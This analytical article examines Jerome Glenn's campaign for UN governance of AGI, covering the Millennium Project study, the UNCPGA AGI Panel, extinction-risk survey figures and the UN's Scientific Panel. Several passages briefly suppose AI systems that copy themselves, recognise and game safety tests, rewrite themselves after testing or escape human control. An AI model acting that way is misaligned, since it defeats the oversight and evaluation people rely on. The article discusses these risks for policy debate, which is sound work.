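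### The panel's objections

Many participants doubted that a developer could prove alignment. One pointed out that people cannot prove each other's alignment. Another called "safety" too vague and suggested starting with red lines, such as a ban on AI that copies itself or advises terrorists on biological weapons, and formally proving that a system cannot cross them.

Glenn's simulations can expose dangerous behaviour, but they cannot show that a system will never behave dangerously, particularly if it can recognise a test or rewrite itself afterwards. A participant's comparison with medicines is more promising. A drug company runs trials and reports the results without having to prove that its product is harmless, and the regulator can revoke the licence if problems appear later. An AGI regulator could work in the same way, but it would have to decide how much risk to accept, and a failed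 AGI might do far more damage than a bad drug before anyone withdrew it.

The training data would be hard to check. One participant noted that a dataset may contain trillions of tokens (words and word fragments) and that companies would resist disclosing them. Others doubted that auditors could agree on what counts as bias. The Project kept the requirement to check the data without answering these objections. Some participants wanted narrow AI to help with regulation generally. It could help read the data, but people would still have to choose which values it looked for. Testing the system's output, as the first participant preferred, seems more practical.

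Secret development is harder to deal with, because a licensing authority cannot audit a system it does not know about. One participant warned that compulsory registration would push developers underground, and proposed giving those who accept monitoring early access to the best chips. Others preferred to track chip shipments and energy use. On dw2, Wood argues that small laboratories are unlikely to have enough computing power to reach a breakthrough first. If so, tracking chips would be a useful check as long as the most advanced AI needs large data centres, but it would not stop a government from hiding its own project.

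Enforcement drew the most scepticism. Participants pointed to the UN's record on nuclear proliferation, landmines and greenhouse gases, and one observed that inspectors can physically examine weapons but would find AGI much harder to check. The Millennium Project replies that most of the panel recognised a common existential threat, so some form of global governance will be necessary, with enforcement by national governments. Even if such a system is needed, it may not work. Leaving enforcement to governments does avoid the need for a UN police force, and aviation, an example given by one participant, shows that national regulators can work to shared rules. However, the government responsible for punishing a leading AI company may also be the one with the strongest interest in that company's success.

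### Scenarios to 2035

The third phase explores how such efforts might turn out, in five scenarios that the Project published in August 2026 as part of a 169-page report on the whole study. Their authors are Glenn, Wood, Goertzel, the Bulgarian AI expert Mariana Todorova and the futurist José Cordeiro. Di Berardo summarises them as follows:

- "Humanity Gets Lucky": countries cooperate before it is too late.
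- "ASI Awakens": AGI develops through decentralised systems.
- "Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister": institutions evolve and AI gains rights.
- "UN AGI Governance": the UN leads a system with several levels of authority.
- "Too Little, Too Late": institutions fail.

Wood had already used "Too little, too late" as a heading in his 2024 story, in which humanity is extinct by 2036. Politicians sign a pledge that an independent licensing body should audit advanced AI before release, but many sign half-heartedly and ignore violations. Secretive developers with far more money stay outside the agreement, and one of them builds the first superintelligence.

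In his slides, Glenn described the third phase as a way to "test" governance models. A scenario can reveal a weakness that is hard to see in a list of rules, as Wood's scenario does by including developers who never apply for a licence. But it cannot test a model as an experiment would, because the author decides whether the model succeeds.

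## What has Glenn asked of the United Nations, and what has come of it?

Glenn's main request is for a special session of the UN General Assembly, a meeting outside its regular timetable, on AGI alone. He hopes it would alert political leaders to AGI and start work on international rules. In September 2024, as Mindplex reported, the Millennium Project and two partner organisations sent the Assembly's incoming president, Philémon Yang, a letter with 230 signatures asking for a session. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI in general, but Glenn was still campaigning for a session on AGI in 2026.

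### Why Glenn wants rules now

In his 2025 essay, Glenn describes how developers could end up in a dangerous race even if they all mean well. Company A thinks it is more responsible than company B, so it feels obliged to build AGI first. B, C and D each think the same about themselves, so they all speed up and may cut corners on safety. Glenn thinks the same applies to military programmes.

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to rivals. A rule that bound every developer would remove this reason to hurry, but a licence required in only one country would not, because a company there could still worry about less careful companies abroad. The argument therefore supports international rules as well as national ones. It also counts against exempting military systems, as the rules in Glenn's survey do.

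The argument works best if developers are really racing out of a sense of duty. If they want profit or national power, knowing that their rivals will slow down too may not stop them, because they would still rather win.

Glenn wants governments to start now because treaties take years. In his November 2025 slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, he aimed for an Assembly session, an international agency and national licensing systems within three years.

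### The nuclear comparison

Glenn draws hope from the Cold War. Many people then thought a nuclear third world war was inevitable, but shared fear of an uncontrolled arms race led to agreements to manage it. In January, Glenn (2026) repeated that fear of an AGI race should lead to similar agreements.

History partly supports him, since governments that deeply distrust each other can evidently accept limits when they all fear the alternative. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

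But the test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. SALT II, a treaty Glenn's biographies say he helped shape, took almost seven years to negotiate, and the United States never ratified it. People had also seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas experts still disagree about whether AGI could escape human control. A serious accident might settle that disagreement, but Glenn wants governments to act before one happens.

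Glenn acknowledges that atomic energy is much simpler to manage than AGI, because uranium cannot rewrite its own atomic code and is not smarter than humans, and because scientists understand how nuclear reactions occur. This is a good reason not to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) unchanged, but it weakens his case for hope. If governments took decades to gain partial control of atomic energy, they are unlikely to control AGI in three years.

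Global warming is a less encouraging precedent. Glenn notes in his essay that people have known about the danger for decades and still have no international system to reverse it. He takes this as a reason to start early on AGI, but it also shows that a shared danger does not reliably produce an effective agreement. Nuclear war threatened leaders themselves with sudden destruction, while the harm from warming is gradual and uneven. Leaders may be more willing to limit AGI if they see it as a threat to themselves rather than a prize. Glenn quotes Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which suggests that some leaders see it as a prize.

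### Do half of AI researchers see a 10% risk of extinction?

Glenn often supports his warnings by saying that half of AI researchers surveyed see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. He uses the figure in his 2025 essay, in slides from The Millennium Project (2025) and in his May 2026 briefing, and each time credits it to the "Center for Human Technology".

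The figure comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The Center for Humane Technology, which is the organisation's correct name, did not run the survey, but its founders popularised the figure in a 2023 talk, *The AI Dilemma*. AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses. Only 162 people answered the question about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 10%, so at least half of them did give 10% or more.

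Glenn's version leaves out disempowerment, in which humanity survives but permanently loses its power over the future. It also leaves out how much the answers varied with the wording of the question. Other respondents, asked about the chance of the same outcomes from AI by any route, gave a median of 5%. That question is broader and includes loss of control, so it should have produced the higher figure. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to different people answering the two questions.

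Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures from a 2022 tournament in which participants debated their forecasts. The median chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 3% among the subject experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. The figures are not directly comparable because the tournament question had a deadline and did not include disempowerment.

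Glenn's "half" is a fair summary of the answers to one question, but it is near the top of the range in the larger survey. More accurately, between about two-fifths and half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. These are opinions about an event with no precedent, and most of the researchers contacted did not reply.

### How the AGI Panel came about

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) called for a panel of AGI experts at its 2024 meeting in Seoul. The Council's chairman, the former South Korean prime minister Han Seung-soo, appointed the members, according to the UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration* (2025). The plan was for five to eight experts, but nine served:

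| Member | Country | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome Glenn, chair | United States | Head of the Millennium Project |
| Renan Araujo | Brazil | Research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
| Yoshua Bengio | Canada | AI scientist and chair of the International AI Safety Report |
| Joon Ho Kwak | South Korea | Technical adviser at the Korean AI Safety Institute |
| Stuart Russell | Britain and United States | Computer scientist at Berkeley |
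| Jaan Tallinn | Estonia | Founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute |
| Mariana Todorova | Bulgaria | Former member of parliament and chair of the Millennium Project's Bulgarian Node |
| José Jaime Villalobos | Costa Rica | Head of multilateral governance at the Future of Life Institute |
| Lan Xue | China | Chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance |

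The panel had more technical authority than Glenn's survey sample, and its members worked together on specific recommendations. But two of them came from the Millennium Project and two from the Future of Life Institute, which had helped pay for Glenn's expert study. No member represented a leading AI company.

The panel's terms of reference, given in *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), the Spanish edition of the UNCPGA's report, required members to stress the urgency of AGI. The terms also described a special session as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a global dialogue. Glenn had been asking for such a session since before the Seoul meeting. Because the terms already favored a session, the panel's support for one is weaker evidence than it would be if the members had started with an open question.

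Fourteen former Assembly presidents welcomed the interim report in Bratislava in April 2025. The Millennium Project announced the final version on 28 May and said that the Assembly's president had received it. The panel recommended a special session to consider four measures:

- A global observatory would track AGI research and give governments early warnings.
- An international certification system would identify good practice and check that AGI is secure, honest and aligned with human values.
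- A framework convention would set shared goals and levels of risk. Measures could range from standards and licensing to joint research centres for the riskiest AGI, along with red lines that developers must not cross.
- A feasibility study would examine whether to create a UN agency for AGI.

A framework convention lets governments agree on general aims first and negotiate the details later. That makes it easier to sign but can delay the parts that change behaviour. Governments adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, but the first binding targets for cutting emissions came in a 1997 protocol that took effect in 2005.

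The panel's proposals are more cautious than Glenn's. He wants national licences and a UN agency, while the panel named licensing as one possible measure and asked only for a study of such an agency.

### Who issued the warning?

NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* wrongly credited the panel's warning to the UN in their headlines. The UNCPGA is a non-profit association of former presidents and not a UN organ, so the report did not express the position of the UN or its member states.

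In 2009, the ambassadors of Saint Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine asked the General Assembly to make the Council an observer, describing it as a think tank (St. Aimee, Al Nafisee and Sergeyev, *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda*, 2009). In the debate that followed, the American delegate objected that the Council was not an intergovernmental organisation and that accepting it would open the way to any prominent think tank (United Nations, *Legal Committee Debates Texts on Observer Status for Council of Presidents*, 2009). Russia agreed, and China noted that the members were individuals. The sponsors withdrew their proposal five days later (United Nations, *Observer status in the General Assembly for the Council of Presidents*). In April 2025, the Council was again seeking observer status.

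Still, the Council gives Glenn access that few campaigners have. Yang, then the Assembly's president, was the guest speaker in Bratislava. Guests at a later dinner for his successor, Annalena Baerbock, discussed the AGI report, UN reform and the choice of the next secretary-general.

### The campaign in 2026

The Club of Rome, a group best known for its 1972 report on the limits to economic growth, joined the campaign on 16 March 2026. Its *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* has 43 signatories, including Glenn, his deputy Ibon Zugasti and the economist Kate Raworth. Most of them work on sustainability, economics or futures research rather than AI. They wanted the president's office to send the AGI Panel's report to every member state, brief governments on it and arrange a special session. They also wanted the UN's new Scientific Panel on AI to form a working group on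 AGI.

Glenn complained in the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) that the Scientific Panel would take a year to produce its first findings. The panel published a preliminary report less than four months later.

In his May briefing, Glenn suggested several next steps to the Council. One was for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, to form a committee to write a model law for licensing the development and use of AGI. This is one of his more practical proposals, because a parliament could adapt the model without waiting for a treaty, and the drafters would have to fill gaps in his licensing plan, such as who chooses the auditors. Glenn had claimed in his November 2025 slides that the Union and 70 parliamentary delegations agreed in September 2023 to cooperate on AGI regulations, but the committee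 was still only an idea more than two years later.

He also listed a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI, which Villalobos was leading at the Future of Life Institute. Another idea was a resolution to create a "Committee of the Willing", a group of interested states that would study a possible agency. The group could start without universal agreement, but its plan would have limited effect if the countries with the leading developers stayed out.

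According to Di Berardo, Glenn spoke in July of quiet moves towards an agreement between the United States and China to regulate their AI race. Her summary names no officials, meetings or terms, so it does not establish that negotiations were under way. But such a deal could matter more than a special session because it would cover many of the leading developers. The SALT talks were also between two powers and outside the UN.

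No state is known to have requested the special session. In May, Glenn still listed a request from member states as an idea for discussion. He has continued to campaign since. Di Berardo (2026), in *AI/AGI Diplomacy and Great Power Rivalry*, announced that Glenn would speak on AGI diplomacy in Bangkok on 4 December, alongside a Chinese researcher and a Bangladeshi ambassador.

Letters to UN officials cannot bring about a special session of the General Assembly without support from governments. Under the UN Charter, the secretary-general calls one at the request of the Security Council or a majority of member states. Under the Assembly's rules, one state can also make the request, and the secretary-general then asks the others whether they agree. The UN has 193 members, so Glenn would need one government to ask and 96 more to agree. Governments can also vote in the Assembly for a resolution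 scheduling a special session.

In *Governance of the transition to AGI*, a 2025 post on his blog dw2, David Wood praised the panel's report but was pessimistic that the UN General Assembly would ever pay enough attention to the subject. He therefore suggested lobbying foreign ministries.

### What the UN did

Governments at the UN chose to work on AI as a whole. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments and others meet in the Dialogue for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York.

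The Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members for three years from February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel publishes a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It is separate from Glenn's AGI Panel, although Bengio has served on both. He co-chairs the Scientific Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

The Independent Scientific Panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. UN News' *The science is here* (2026) lists seven areas, from advances in AI science to human rights and child safety, but AGI is not one of them. At the launch, recorded in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait. Ressa warned of risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" in a statement published by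 the United Nations.

The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Johnson reported in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that Guterres called for far-reaching worldwide controls on AI. He was especially concerned about autonomous weapons and the protection of children.

Glenn and Guterres agree on the need for speed, but the UN has created much weaker institutions than Glenn wants. The Scientific Panel could do part of the proposed observatory's work, although a yearly assessment is a poor substitute for an early warning. The Dialogue gives governments somewhere to discuss rules, but neither body can certify or license an AGI.

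### Objections and replies

Some experts think present harms should come first. In his May briefing, before the Scientific Panel's report was published, Glenn presented a message from Bengio about the panel. According to Glenn, Bengio wrote that the panel had no AGI working group, though one group was studying misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. He said most members were much more worried about current harms, inequality, human rights, the environment and the concentration of power, and some resisted including risks they considered hypothetical. He wrote that the resistance came from ordinary academics as well as members with industry ties. He expected the report to mention AI deception but not the loss of control that might follow.

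The members had a reasonable case, because a scientific panel can measure harms that have already happened, while evidence about a future loss of control is indirect. Glenn replies that the UN's existing initiatives have drawn attention to current AI but not to AGI, and that waiting for certainty could leave no time to act. The AGI Panel's list of dangers also includes inequality and concentrated power, so the two agendas overlap. One working group among several would address Glenn's concern without neglecting present harms, but a special session would take more of governments' time.

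Critics who call new UN bodies premature also fear that regulation could stop useful innovation. Glenn calls this short-sighted. His panel's feasibility study is a better answer, because it could establish whether the existing agencies leave gaps. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence took a middle position in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It did not recommend an international AI agency for the time being, but thought that states might need a stronger institution if the risks became more serious.

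The US government's objection is the hardest to overcome. *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), a Fair Observer opinion piece that favours Glenn's approach, says the US argued against the Scientific Panel and did not support its creation. The piece lists fears that UN oversight would weaken countries' sovereignty and competitiveness, and that open societies and states with tight digital controls would fight over the panel's direction. The Trump administration has also publicly rejected global governance of AI.

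Glenn answers that companies and countries cannot escape the race by themselves. He also notes that the United States initiated one of the Assembly's two earlier resolutions on AI, though it did so in 2024, under President Biden. Neither point gives the present administration much reason to accept UN inspectors. Without American participation, a convention would leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agreement with China might be easier for Washington to accept because it would not require UN oversight, but it would still limit American companies.
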